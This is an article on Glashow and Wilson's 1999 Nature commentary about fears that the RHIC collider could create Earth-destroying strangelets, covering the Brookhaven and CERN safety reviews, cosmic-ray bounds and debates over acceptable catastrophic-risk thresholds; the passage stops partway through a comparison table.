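# Glashow and Wilson's "Taking serious risks seriously" and the risk of catastrophe from experiments

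## The 1999 commentary and the collider scare behind it

"Taking serious risks seriously" is a two-page commentary by the Harvard physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, which Nature published on 9 December 1999. It discusses a fear that had spread through the newspapers that summer that a new particle accelerator on Long Island, New York, might produce a speck of exotic matter able to consume the Earth. Glashow and Wilson held that the fear deserved a proper answer, not just the word "unlikely", and that two groups of physicists had by then given one with calculations.

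Glashow, a theorist of elementary particles, had shared the 1979 Nobel Prize in Physics for helping to unify the theories of electromagnetism and the weak nuclear force. Wilson was an experimental physicist who also made a career of studying risk. The Society for Risk Analysis counts him among its founding members, and the Harvard Gazette (2019) reports that he received a 2007 engineering award citing his methods for assessing the risks of nuclear power and other hazards.

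The collider started up in 2000, but writers on catastrophic risk still cite the commentary for its reasoning, which applies to any experiment that might do unlimited harm. Calogero's *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?* (2001), Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) and Johnson's *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) all quote it at some length. The account of the argument below is based on those quotations.

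### The collider and the strangelet

The machine was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, or RHIC, at the US Department of Energy's Brookhaven National Laboratory. Its operators stripped gold atoms of electrons and sent the nuclei in opposite directions round a ring 2.4 miles long, at 99.995 per cent of the speed of light, until they collided head-on. Kapusta (2008) explains in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* that the aim was to make a quark-gluon plasma. Quarks are the particles inside protons and neutrons, and gluons carry the force that holds them there. Above about two trillion degrees, the quarks should be free, as they were when the universe was less than a microsecond old.

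RHIC differed from earlier colliders in the number of quarks it would bring together (hundreds in one gold-gold collision) and in the volume over which they would reach high energy densities. People worried about strangelets at this kind of collider because a strangelet needs a great many quarks in one place. RHIC's energy alone did not set it apart. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the safety report that Brookhaven commissioned from Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, pointed out that a batter hitting a fastball involves more total energy than a collision in any accelerator, and that earlier machines had already collided individual quarks harder than RHIC would.

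A strangelet is a hypothetical small lump of matter made of up, down and strange quarks. Ordinary nuclei contain only the first two kinds. The strange quark is heavier, so adding it takes energy. But identical quarks cannot share the same state, so in a dense lump with only two kinds, additional quarks must occupy states of higher and higher energy. Strange quarks can instead occupy low-energy states of their own. If this lowers the lump's energy by more than their extra mass raises it, strange matter could be more stable than ordinary nuclei, as the physicists Arnold Bodmer and Edward Witten suggested in 1971 and 1984 respectively.

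In that case, ordinary matter would not collapse on its own. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, the parallel analysis from the European laboratory CERN, explained that an iron nucleus would have to convert about 56 of its quarks at nearly the same time, because the half-converted stages may be no lighter than iron. The danger would come from a lump of strange matter already large enough to grow in small steps.

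Whether a strangelet could grow depends at first on its electric charge. Equal numbers of up, down and strange quarks have zero total charge, but because strange quarks are heavier, a strangelet should contain slightly fewer of them, leaving it slightly positive. A positive strangelet would repel atomic nuclei, which are also positive, gather a cloud of electrons and sit harmlessly in whatever solid it had landed in. A negative strangelet would pull nuclei in.

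Dar and colleagues followed the hypothetical process from there. A negative strangelet comes to rest in matter, then attracts and absorbs a nucleus. The merged object may be positive for a while, but it can lose positive charge by capturing electrons or emitting positrons (the electron's positive counterpart). If negative charge is its natural state, it becomes negative again and absorbs another nucleus. At roughly 0.3 billionths of a gram, it is too heavy for the material beneath it to support and sinks to the centre of the Earth. Past about 1.5 billionths of a gram, it is larger than an atom and its charge no longer matters, because gravity and the thermal motion of the surrounding atoms keep bringing it more matter. It ends up as a sphere with about the mass of the Earth and a radius of some 100 metres. If the conversion were fast, the energy released would blow the planet apart in something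 like a supernova.

### From a reader's letter to Nature, March to December 1999

Physicists had privately considered a similar fear once before. At a conference in 1974, somebody asked whether a proposed superdense form of nuclear matter could grow if it existed. In January 1978, a committee recruited by Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California spent a day and a half on the question as it applied to the laboratory's own accelerator, and unanimously found no danger. Two of its reasons reappeared in 1999: positively charged matter would repel nuclei, and cosmic rays of comparable energy had been hitting the Moon for billions of years without effect. The committee's findings filled about a page, and when Kapusta later asked the laboratory director's office for a copy, the staff could not find one.

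Public concern about RHIC followed a March 1999 Scientific American article on the collider, Madhusree Mukerjee's "A Little Big Bang", which prompted worried readers to write in. The July issue printed a letter from one of them, Walter Wagner. Held's mailing-list post *Dangerous Ion Colliding Experiment?* (1999) preserves the letter and the reply. Wagner asked whether RHIC was certain to stay below the energy at which a miniature black hole might form. His own calculations indicated it would, but he acknowledged that they might be wrong.

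The magazine had Frank Wilczek, a theorist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton who later won a Nobel Prize, write the reply. Wilczek wrote that scientists must take such possibilities very seriously even when the risk seems remote, and he dismissed the black hole as incredible because the collisions would come nowhere near the densities required. Wagner had not asked about strangelets, but Wilczek added that there was a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that RHIC would make them, and that one might worry about an "ice-9" transition, named after the substance in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes all the water it touches. He judged this "not plausible" too, because strangelets would start out very small and were "not aggressive". Dar and colleagues suspected that this passage set off the scare. Kapusta, a nuclear theorist, doubted that it would comfort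 anyone outside physics.

On 18 July, two days after the first beam went round the ring, the Sunday Times of London published a story headed "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". *Disaster caused by Heavy Ion Collisions at RHIC?* (Brindejonc and van Hees, 2000) reprints the text, which is calmer than its headline. Robert Jaffe of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), one of the originators of strangelet theory, told the newspaper that the risk was exceedingly small but that the probability of something unusual was "not zero". John Nelson, who led the British team at RHIC, called any risk "astonishingly unlikely", "but I could not prove it". (Six years later, Kapusta read out the line in an after-dinner talk, and a listener who identified himself as Nelson said the newspaper had misquoted him.) Within days of the story, Jaffe told the New York newspaper Newsday that the notion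 of a catastrophe was "preposterous" and less likely than a spaceship landing in Texas.

Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, said in a statement on 19 July that responsible scientists had examined these questions and concluded that there was "no chance" of disaster. He had also asked experts to write a comprehensive report on the safety of each scenario. One member of the public wrote back to ask why anybody needed a report if there was no chance. Physics World's *Newspaper heightens collider fears* (1999) reports that the laboratory received many calls, letters and e-mails, some from as far away as India and Australia.

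Accounts differ on what prompted the report. The Sunday Times reported that Marburger set up the committee in the week before its story, but Marburger told Newsday that he had decided on it several weeks earlier. Wong, in *The Safety of Strangelets*, a later piece for Scientific American, presents it as Marburger's response to the newspapers. The difference matters somewhat because critics later asked whether the exercise was an inquiry or public relations.

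The committee consisted of four physicists: Jaffe, who chaired it, Wit Busza of MIT, Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Wilczek. Sandweiss had led a search for strangelets at an older Brookhaven accelerator. They dated their report 28 September, and the laboratory announced it on 6 October, two days after celebrating the collider's commissioning. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC* (1999) quotes Jaffe as finding "no credible mechanisms" for a catastrophe and no reason for delay. The CERN paper went online on 25 October. Its three authors worked separately from the Brookhaven committee but were hardly outsiders, since CERN was planning its own heavy-ion experiment at higher energy. They concluded that "beyond reasonable doubt" RHIC would not endanger the planet.

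According to Calogero, Nature rejected the CERN paper because the topic was not of sufficient general interest. The editors still asked to be told if it was published elsewhere, since they might then want to run a comment on it, and this led to Glashow and Wilson's commentary. Physics Letters B received the paper on 2 November, accepted it the next day and published it in the issue of 16 December. The commentary had appeared in Nature a week earlier.

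Glashow was reviewing work by a former co-author. In 1984 he and De Rújula, one of the CERN paper's authors, published an article on strange matter in Nature, and the CERN paper relies on it for the mass at which a growing strangelet would sink through the Earth. This connection does not make Glashow's judgement wrong.

### What Glashow and Wilson argued

The commentary centres on four conditions, whose likelihood Glashow and Wilson rated in words. Strangelets must exist (conceivable), form reasonably stable lumps (unlikely) and carry negative charge (although theory strongly favours positive), and RHIC must be able to create small ones (exceedingly unlikely). If all four conditions held, they wrote, "there just might be a problem", because a newborn strangelet could absorb nuclei until it had consumed the Earth.

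The ratings match what specialists thought at the time. Jaffe and colleagues reported that searches had found no stable strange matter anywhere, that surface effects should make small lumps of it fall apart, and that the most stable mixture of quarks was overwhelmingly likely to be positively charged. A strangelet is a cold, fragile assembly of hundreds of quarks, so it was unlikely to form at RHIC, where a gold-gold collision produces a fireball that throws its fragments outward.

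A disaster requires all four conditions together, which offers some reassurance. But Glashow and Wilson did not estimate the probability of any of them, and doing so would have been hard. Whether strangelets exist, hold together and carry negative charge is a fixed fact about nature, so "unlikely" here describes how far physicists trusted a theory they could not yet solve for objects of this kind. The CERN group said the theory was too weak to decide with confidence whether strangelets are stable.

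Glashow and Wilson called the worry "a fair concern: one that must be raised" because none of the four conditions was known to be impossible. Johnson compares this with an August 1999 interview in MIT's student newspaper, in which Jaffe called the safety question "absurd" and said that Marburger had to take it up because ignoring it would have damaged the laboratory's reputation. Jaffe agreed with Glashow and Wilson that RHIC was safe, but they disagreed about whether the public had been entitled to ask about its safety.

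In the sentence that later writers quote most, Glashow and Wilson then say that "the word 'unlikely', however many times it is repeated, just isn't enough" to calm our fears of a total disaster. This reads as a fair comment on the whole summer, in which Wilczek, Nelson and Jaffe had each offered some version of that word. It applies equally to the commentary's own chain of conditions, since every condition after the first is some form of "unlikely". Glashow and Wilson evidently believed their summary of the theory, but they were conceding that it could not settle the question by itself.

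Glashow and Wilson thought evidence from nature settled the question. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space that include heavy nuclei, have been striking the Moon and one another for billions of years at energies like RHIC's. If such collisions readily produced dangerous strangelets, the Moon would be gone and stars would explode more often than astronomers observe. The survival of the Moon and stars therefore limits the probability that any one collision starts a runaway. Combining that limit with the number of planned collisions gives an upper bound on the risk at RHIC. This argument depends much less on quark theory than the four conditions do, so it can add something to them.

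Glashow and Wilson reported the Brookhaven committee's version of the argument, which uses the Moon, and quoted its statement that cosmic rays give "ample reassurance". They also quoted the CERN group's phrase "beyond reasonable doubt", and wrote that the two papers had "answered decisively" the question of safety. Calogero noticed that they did not mention a conflict between these sources. The CERN group had found a gap in the argument from the Moon, so it used the stars instead.

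The commentary ends by observing that the risks were always minimal but that "it is reassuring to know that someone has bothered to calculate them". This is slightly imprecise, because the cosmic-ray arguments had produced upper bounds on the risk, not the risk itself. The true risk could be anywhere from zero to just under the bound, so how reassuring a bound is depends on how low it is and how low it needs to be.

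Kent observes that Glashow and Wilson did not compare the collider risk with the risk criteria applied to other hazardous activities, such as regulators' limits for radioactive waste. He finds the same omission in the Brookhaven report, the CERN paper and Marburger's public statement. It is surprising in Wilson's case, because comparing risks was a large part of his work. "Answered decisively" implies that the bounds were low enough, but the quoted passages give no figure for what would have been too high.

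## Putting an upper limit on the probability: the Brookhaven safety review

The Brookhaven committee considered three possible disasters: a black hole that swallows the Earth, a collapse of the vacuum, and a dangerous strangelet. Jaffe and colleagues ruled out the black hole with a short calculation and relied on cosmic rays for the vacuum. They spent most of their pages on the strangelet, where neither method worked as cleanly. They expressed the risk as the probability of one dangerous event during RHIC's lifetime, assumed to be ten years at full intensity and about 2×10¹¹ (200 billion) gold-gold collisions.

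Their review exists in two versions. Glashow and Wilson quoted the first, from September 1999. In the 2000 revision, the reviewers corrected a figure, lowered their bounds and relied on them much less. The figures below come from the revision except where noted.

### Black holes and the vacuum

A mass M becomes a black hole when it occupies a region so small that light cannot escape. The usual measure of how close it is to this point is 2GM/Rc², where R is the size of the region, G is Newton's gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. This ratio is about a billionth for the Earth. A black hole forms when the ratio reaches 1, because the escape velocity then equals the speed of light.

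Jaffe and colleagues made assumptions that favoured the formation of a black hole. They put all the energy of a collision into the volume of a single flattened nucleus, and they ignored the particles' electric charge and motion, both of which would resist a collapse. They calculated that the collision would still reach only 10⁻²² of the threshold for a black hole. The mass and size they printed give about 3×10⁻³³, so their error overstated the danger, but both figures are more than twenty powers of ten too small for a black hole to form. They measured quantum effects of gravity by the chance that two colliding particles emit a graviton (the hypothetical particle of gravity), which they put at 10⁻³⁴.

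The physicist Horatiu Nastase later wrote that RHIC could produce the analogue of a black hole. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Black Holes at RHIC?* explains that he meant something that mathematically resembles a black hole in an imaginary world with a different number of dimensions, and that it could not swallow anything.

A catastrophic change in the vacuum was harder to rule out by theory. Physicists think empty space has a structure, which may be metastable rather than in its lowest-energy state. If so, a violent enough disturbance could push a small region into a lower-energy state, and the change would spread at the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. Theory suggested that this would take far higher energy densities than RHIC's, but the reviewers did not think theory alone could give a compelling bound on the probability.

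They used Piet Hut and Martin Rees's 1983 estimate of how many cosmic-ray collisions had taken place in the part of the universe whose light has had time to reach us. If any of those collisions had triggered such a decay, the decay would have reached us too. The updated estimate for collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energy or above is about 10⁴⁷. Dividing RHIC's 2×10¹¹ collisions by this number gives a bound of 2×10⁻³⁶. Nuclei as heavy as gold are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays, and a gold-gold collision needs two of them, so the count drops by a factor of 10¹⁰ and the bound rises to 2×10⁻²⁶. The evidence is a little weaker than it seems, since nobody could be alive to record a decay that had already reached the Earth, but the margin is enormous.

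### Why theory counts against a dangerous strangelet

A strangelet disaster requires the four conditions that Glashow and Wilson listed, and Jaffe and colleagues gave physical reasons for doubting each.

For a catastrophe to occur, strange matter must be stable in bulk without the pressure found inside a neutron star. Rough calculations showed that the gluon forces between its quarks are repulsive on average and tend to push a lump apart, so stability requires parameter values that physicists did not favour. Experimenters had also looked for strangelets left over in ordinary matter. A strangelet with the mass of 100 protons might have a charge of only 7 and so behave chemically like abnormally heavy nitrogen. Searches for such heavy isotopes found nothing.

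Small lumps must also survive, because a collision cannot make large ones. Surface tension makes small lumps less stable, and the reviewers thought stability unlikely below a mass number of 10 to 30 (the mass number is the number of quarks divided by three, since a proton contains three). But to be dangerous, a strangelet only has to last about 10⁻⁷ seconds, long enough to cross the detector and stop in the shielding.

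To cause a catastrophe, the strangelet must be negatively charged. The scarcity of strange quarks favours a positive charge, but gluon forces repel strange quarks less than the lighter kinds. If these forces were strong enough, strange quarks would predominate and the charge would become negative, but forces this strong would also push the strangelet apart.

Lastly, RHIC must be able to make such a strangelet. Physicists compared this to producing an ice cube in a furnace. The reviewers estimated the probability using a model in which fragments stick together as they fly out of a collision. Data from the AGS, an older Brookhaven accelerator, showed that each extra proton or neutron makes a cluster 50 times rarer, and the usual estimate was that each strange quark makes it another five times rarer. A strangelet with mass number 20, a charge of −1 and 22 strange quarks should therefore appear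 once in about 10⁴⁶ collisions, which gives a probability of 2×10⁻³⁵ over RHIC's lifetime.

That exponent is too uncertain to take literally. In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues estimated that a positively charged strangelet of the same mass would appear once in 10⁴³ collisions under the sticking model, and once in 2×10²⁷ under a model that treats the fireball as being in thermal equilibrium. At either rate, a machine that makes 2×10¹¹ collisions would almost certainly never produce one, but the two estimates differ by about sixteen powers of ten. The reviewers said it was hard to make a quantitative estimate for something so unlikely.

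### What the Moon's survival proves

The argument from the Moon does not require such an estimate. The Moon has no atmosphere, its rock contains iron, and cosmic rays contain iron too. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that iron nuclei with at least the energy of the AGS beam strike iron nuclei on the lunar surface about 6×10¹⁰ times a second. At that rate, the Moon undergoes as many collisions in under four seconds as RHIC was planned to produce in ten years. Over five billion years, or about 1.5×10¹⁷ seconds, the total is roughly 10²⁸ collisions.

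The first version gives the same total but a rate of 2×10¹³ a second, which does not produce that total when multiplied by the time elapsed. The revised rate does, and it also follows from the reviewers' other figures: about 5×10¹² energetic iron nuclei hit the Moon each second, and 1.2 per cent of the atoms they meet are iron.

Neither version explains how the Moon's survival limits the risk at RHIC, but the calculation is short. Suppose every collision has the same small probability q of starting a runaway. The expected number of runaways in n collisions is N = nq, and if n is large and the collisions are independent, the probability of no runaways is e⁻ᴺ. If N were 10, the Moon would have had about one chance in 22,000 of surviving. If N were 3, it would have had a 5 per cent chance, and if N were 1, a 37 per cent chance. The Moon's existence is therefore strong evidence against N = 10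 but almost none against N = 1.

Setting N to 1 gives the largest q that is comfortably consistent with the Moon's survival, about 10⁻²⁸. RHIC's 2×10¹¹ collisions would then carry a total risk of 2×10⁻¹⁷. Using N = 3, for 95 per cent confidence, would raise this to 6×10⁻¹⁷, a trivial difference compared with the other uncertainties.

### The CERN objection

This calculation assumes that a strangelet made on the Moon would be as dangerous as one made at RHIC. Dar and colleagues saw that this assumption might not hold. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary lunar nucleus, the debris from the middle of the collision flies onward at nearly the speed of light. At RHIC, two beams meet with equal and opposite momentum, so the debris from the middle can be almost at rest.

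If strangelets form only in the middle, the Moon's survival would be no evidence that RHIC is safe. A strangelet should be about as fragile as an ordinary nucleus, so on the Moon it would very probably break up before it came to rest, while at RHIC it could drift out of the detector and stop intact. The same problem applies to the Earth's survival of earlier experiments such as CERN's NA50, which fired lead nuclei at a stationary target and gathered as many collisions as RHIC would in a century.

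Dar and colleagues acknowledged that physicists expected the opposite. A strangelet needs many protons and neutrons to form, and most of these stay in the remnants of the two original nuclei. In a lunar collision, one of those remnants is nearly at rest. Jaffe and colleagues called the production pattern that defeats the lunar argument "bizarre".

They did, however, allow for break-up. In the first version, they assumed that one lunar strangelet in ten million would survive to do harm. In the revision, they took into account that, on the same model, most strangelets made at RHIC would break up too, so a lunar strangelet was about one millionth as likely to survive as one made at RHIC. This change lowered every bound by a factor of ten.

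The bounds also depend on which lunar collisions count as a fair substitute for RHIC's. The table lists the reviewers' cases. The first version of the review gave how many dangerous strangelets to expect on the Moon if RHIC made one, and Kent later converted those numbers into probabilities.

| Lunar collisions used as a substitute | Number over the Moon's life | Bound for RHIC, first version | Bound for RHIC, revised version |
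|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, AGS energy | 10²⁸ | 2×10⁻¹⁰ | 2×10⁻¹¹ |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 2×10²² | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron, AGS energy | 10²³ | 2×10⁻⁵ | 2×10⁻⁶ |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron, RHIC energy | 2×10¹⁷ | none | none |

Jaffe and colleagues put most weight on iron at AGS energy, because they expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies and thought iron heavy enough to stand in for gold. Both opinions are reasonable, but they concern how strangelets form, and the argument from the Moon was supposed to make such opinions unnecessary. The row that most resembles RHIC also has no bound. Kent (2000), deliberately playing devil's advocate in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, noted that the lunar bounds fail, even without an unusual assumption about speeds, if only collisions between two gold-like nuclei produce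 dangerous strangelets at a significant rate.

### Counting exploding stars

Dar and colleagues therefore looked for a natural version of a collider and found one in interstellar space, where two cosmic rays occasionally meet almost head-on with nearly equal energies. A strangelet from such a collision would be slow enough to survive. It would come to rest in the surrounding gas and end up inside the star that formed when the gas collapsed. The star would then turn into strange matter and probably explode.

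Let p be the probability that one gold-gold collision produces a slow, dangerous strangelet. The CERN group estimated that ten billion years of cosmic-ray collisions would have left about 10⁻⁴¹p strangelets in each cubic centimetre of the galaxy. A star like the Sun forms from the material in some 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres, so it would contain 10¹⁶p strangelets on average. A typical galaxy has about 25 billion stars and fewer than five supernovae every thousand years. If explosions caused by strangelets add at most 50% to the number of supernovae, p must be below 10⁻¹⁹. The probability that RHIC's 2×10¹¹ collisions over ten years produce a dangerous strangelet is then below 2×10⁻⁸.

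A star that took much longer to convert would not look like a supernova, so Dar and colleagues considered slow disasters separately. Slowly converting stars would still give off light, and their combined light cannot exceed that of the normal stars in a galaxy. On the most pessimistic assumption, that a star takes a hundred times as long to convert as the Earth would, the bound is a hundred times weaker, at 2×10⁻⁶ over ten years.

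They summed up their main result by saying that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that this is wrong. If p were at the limit, the expected number of disasters would reach one after RHIC had run for 500 million years, and by the survival formula the Earth would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting that long.

The bound also depends on how fast a strangelet can travel and still survive a collision with a nucleus. Dar and colleagues assumed a tenth of the speed of light, by analogy with ordinary nuclei. The bound varies with the inverse cube of that speed, so if the true speed were a hundredth of the speed of light, the bound would be a thousand times weaker. Kent regarded the assumed speed as the weakest point in their argument.

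### Strangelets that decay on the way to a star

Another gap invalidates the supernova bound completely. The argument requires strangelets to last for the millions of years that gas takes to become a star. If they are instead metastable and decay after, say, a thousandth of a second, those made in space would vanish long before any star could absorb them. But one made at RHIC would stop in solid matter within a fraction of a microsecond and could then absorb nuclei there and grow into something more stable, so a normal rate of supernovae would not show that the Earth is safe.

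Jaffe and colleagues described this possibility in their revision and thanked Kent and Wagner for corresponding with them about it, but they thought it was contrived. They estimated that a strangelet able to decay by shedding protons or neutrons would rarely last even 10⁻⁷ seconds, and that the kind RHIC was least unlikely to produce would be the lightest and shortest-lived.

Metastability does not weaken the lunar argument, because a strangelet that came to rest in lunar rock would have as much time to react as one at RHIC. Slow production does not weaken the supernova argument. Both bounds fail only if both assumptions hold, but the astronomical evidence does not rule that out. The reviewers conceded that worst-case reasoning therefore left "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the risk.

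They replied that they did not need one. The assumptions that invalidate the bounds do not make a dangerous strangelet more likely, and several separate theoretical arguments would all have to fail before RHIC could produce one. They now said they did not consider the cosmic-ray evidence central to the case for safety.

This position is defensible and the physics behind it is good, but it is a retreat from the first version, in which the reviewers said that whenever possible they tried not to rely on theory alone. Within a year of Glashow and Wilson's complaint about the word "unlikely", they were relying mainly on theoretical reasons for thinking the disaster unlikely. Combining theory with the bounds helps less than one might hope because, as Kent notes, a mistake in the theory could also undermine the assumptions used to derive the bounds.

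### Evidence since 2000

Some later evidence strengthened the theory. Wong reported on calculations published in November 2000 by Jes Madsen of the University of Aarhus, who found that light strangelets are extremely unstable, medium-sized ones must be positively charged, and heavy ones are hard to make in a fireball.

RHIC's own data mattered more, and CERN had reason to use them because its Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would collide lead nuclei at about thirty times RHIC's energy. Natural collisions at that energy are much rarer, and Dar and colleagues had calculated that their safety margin would shrink by a factor of about 53,000. That raises the upper limit from 2×10⁻⁸ to roughly one in a thousand over ten years. They advised improving the limits or relying more on the theory of heavy-ion collisions.

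*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), which CERN commissioned, used RHIC's results to support that theory. The proportions of different particles in RHIC's gold collisions matched those expected from matter heated to about 1.6 trillion degrees. Even rare particles with three strange quarks fitted the pattern. At such temperatures most strangelets would melt.

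The data were also evidence against "distillation", a proposed process in which the plasma cools slowly and sheds strange antiquarks until a strangelet remains. The Brookhaven reviewers had identified it as the only mechanism that might work better at RHIC than at lower energies. Distillation requires a long-lived plasma with a large surplus of protons and neutrons, but RHIC's plasma had a small surplus and fell apart within 10⁻²³ seconds.

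By then RHIC had also collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron nuclei in size. The same oven model described the results, and the particles' speeds were spread at least as widely as the Brookhaven reviewers had assumed for strangelets. Ellis and colleagues took this as support for the lunar argument, in particular for using iron in place of gold. The results do support it, but they come from ordinary particles and apply to strangelets only if strangelets form in a similar way. Direct searches at RHIC found no strangelets. The report acknowledges that the supernova argument still fails if strangelets decay much faster than stars form.

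Physicists had expected the plasma at RHIC to behave like a weakly interacting gas, but it turned out to be a nearly perfect liquid, as Dunlop and Fischer (2026) recall in *The many lives of RHIC*. This is a reason for some modesty about theoretical expectations in a new regime, though it has no direct bearing on strangelets.

RHIC made its last collisions on 6 February 2026, between beams of oxygen nuclei, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *A Smashing Success* (2026). Engineers are now dismantling one of its two rings to make way for an electron-ion collider. WSHU's *Brookhaven National Laboratory’s collider goes out with a bang* (2026) reports more than 300 trillion collisions since 2000. That figure covers all collisions, including those between protons, so it is not comparable with the 200 billion gold collisions originally planned.

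By the formula used for the Moon, the Earth's survival is evidence only against an expected number of fast disasters well above one. Johnson adds that the effects of a slow process would not be visible yet. Jaffe and colleagues expected a dangerous strangelet to grow exponentially at first, but they did not say how quickly. Dar and colleagues did not try to estimate how long a strangelet would take to become heavy enough to sink, and their slow case allows for a process that takes billions of years.

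## Deciding how small a probability is acceptable, and who decides

By the end of 1999 physicists had published several upper limits on the risk from RHIC, but nobody had said how low a limit needed to be. Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, thought this left the reassurances without a basis. As far as he could tell, no one had ever seriously examined how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead. He accepted that the disaster was very unlikely and set aside whether theory alone could rule it out. But he objected to the suggestion, which he found in both 1999 papers and in Glashow and Wilson's commentary, that the limits were reassuring by themselves.

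### From a probability to expected deaths

Kent multiplied each bound by the number of people a disaster would kill, then about six billion. The CERN group's main bound, 2×10⁻⁸ over RHIC's ten years, allows up to 120 expected deaths. Their bound for a slow disaster, 2×10⁻⁶, allows up to 12,000, and the weakest bound in Brookhaven's revised review, 10⁻⁵, allows up to 60,000. Only the lowest lunar bound, 2×10⁻¹¹, gives a figure below one, about 0.12.

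These figures are averages, and the most likely number of deaths is zero. Kent used them anyway because society treats the loss of many lives as at least proportionally worse than the loss of one, and because sensible people generally avoid gambles with very large losses. By this reasoning, a 2×10⁻⁸ chance of killing everybody is at least as bad as the certainty of killing 120 people. Kent thought RHIC would clearly never have won political approval if it had been certain to kill 120 members of the public. He guessed that most people would tolerate at most about ten deaths.

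For any one person, 2×10⁻⁸ is a tiny risk, roughly an American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year. The bound looks negligible for an individual but alarming from Kent's point of view, because the catastrophe would kill everyone at once.

Alvaro De Rújula of the CERN group told New Scientist that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. If he meant that the result is not a forecast, he was right. Kent himself wrote that the true risk is precisely zero if current theory is correct. Kapusta similarly argued that somebody eventually wins a lottery, however long the odds, but RHIC might never destroy the Earth no matter how long it ran. Kent's figures are upper limits, however, and he used them to test whether a bound is sufficient on its own. He asked whether we would proceed if we knew that the risk was as high as the bound allows. If we would not, the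 case for safety needs more than the bound.

Theory could supply more, but nobody knew how much. Calogero, a theoretical physicist in Rome, described an eminent colleague who wanted to multiply the small probability from theory by the small limit from cosmic rays. Calogero answered with the example of a box that holds one black ball and one white. Theory and a record of past draws each give a probability of one half for drawing the black ball, but nobody should multiply the two and conclude that the probability is a quarter.

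### The withdrawn reassurances

Kent also found that both groups had misread their own figures. The CERN group did so in its claim about 500 million safe years, and the first version of the Brookhaven review contained a similar mistake. It described the CERN bound as 10⁸ times lower than safety required, but a risk 10⁸ times higher would be about 20 per cent a year, and at that rate the Earth would probably last no more than a few years.

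The other mistake concerned the lunar bound of one in 10,000, which the Brookhaven reviewers said left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent wrote that "no sane person" would try to reassure the public with such a figure, and in 2015 he suggested how the reviewers might have gone wrong. If RHIC were certain to make a dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 of them on the Moon and almost certainly destroyed it, so the Moon's survival seems to leave an enormous margin. But if RHIC had only a one-in-10,000 chance of making one, the expected number on the Moon would fall to one, and the Moon's survival is hardly any evidence against a chance that small.

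After Kent raised these points, the reviewers removed the reassuring descriptions. They wrote in the revision that they did not attempt "to decide what is an acceptable upper limit" or to weigh the probability of a disaster against its severity. They also removed the sentence about "ample reassurance" that Glashow and Wilson had quoted, so the commentary's "answered decisively" now rests partly on a claim the reviewers no longer make.

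Kent thought the revision was an adequate scientific response but a poor public one. He understood that the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the first version. He knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to obtain new authorisation or to tell the press that the argument had changed, and in April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original.

### Proposed limits

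Kent derived his own limit from British policy on nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board required operators of a disposal site to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below one in a million a year for the people most exposed. Such accidents would typically kill fewer than ten people. Kent took five as representative and reasoned that an accident killing a billion times as many people should be at least a billion times less likely. On this basis, the annual risk of a global catastrophe should be well below 10⁻¹⁵.

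He then added future generations, whom the Board's guidelines protect at least as well as people alive now. If ten billion people live on Earth at any time, each for a hundred years, and the planet stays habitable for another billion years, its destruction would prevent about 10¹⁷ lives. That is ten million times the present population, so the limit falls to 10⁻²² a year. Kent acknowledged that this step was controversial, because it is unclear who bears the loss when people never come to exist.

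Even the weaker limit depends on a debatable conversion. The Board's figure of one in a million limits the annual risk to each individual, and at the main CERN bound an individual's annual risk from RHIC would be 2×10⁻⁹, which is 500 times lower. Kent turned the figure into a limit on total expected deaths, which at a risk of 10⁻¹⁵ a year comes to about six millionths of a death annually. This is far stricter than his own guess about public opinion, since ten deaths over RHIC's ten years would correspond to a risk of about 1.7×10⁻¹⁰ a year, more than 100,000 times higher than 10⁻¹⁵. The argument from 120 deaths is therefore much stronger than the argument for any particular limit.

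Calogero instead based his limit on natural risks. Astronomers put the chance that an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across will hit the Earth at about 10⁻⁸ a year, and such an impact would probably end human life. He thought an artificial risk should be lower than any natural one, perhaps by a factor of 10,000, and said he would probably approve a worthwhile project with a reliably guaranteed risk below 10⁻¹² a year. This limit was for large projects that few institutions can afford. If six billion people each claimed the right to run a risk of that size, the combined risk would be 0.6 per cent a year and humanity could expect to last only a century or two.

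Several people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a looser version, known as the asteroid test. Under this test, an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. Kent put that natural risk at 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ a year, after allowing for the chance that some people would survive. A stricter form requires the artificial risk to be very much smaller.

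Kent did not see why one danger should make another acceptable. Everyone alive will die within about 120 years, but nobody would forgive an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year on the grounds that it hardly changed the total number of deaths. Asteroids are also not an unavoidable background risk, since people may learn to deflect them. The objection also applies to Calogero's limit, which is a version of the same test with a large safety factor. Kent acknowledged that many thoughtful people accept such comparisons, but he saw no consensus that would justify imposing a risk on everyone.

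The table compares these limits with three of the published bounds, spread evenly over ten years.

| Proposed annual limit | CERN main bound (2×10⁻⁹ a year) | Lowest revised lunar bound (2×10⁻¹² a year) | Highest revised lunar bound (10⁻⁶ a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid test, 10⁻⁹ | 2 times too high | low enough | 1,000 times too high |
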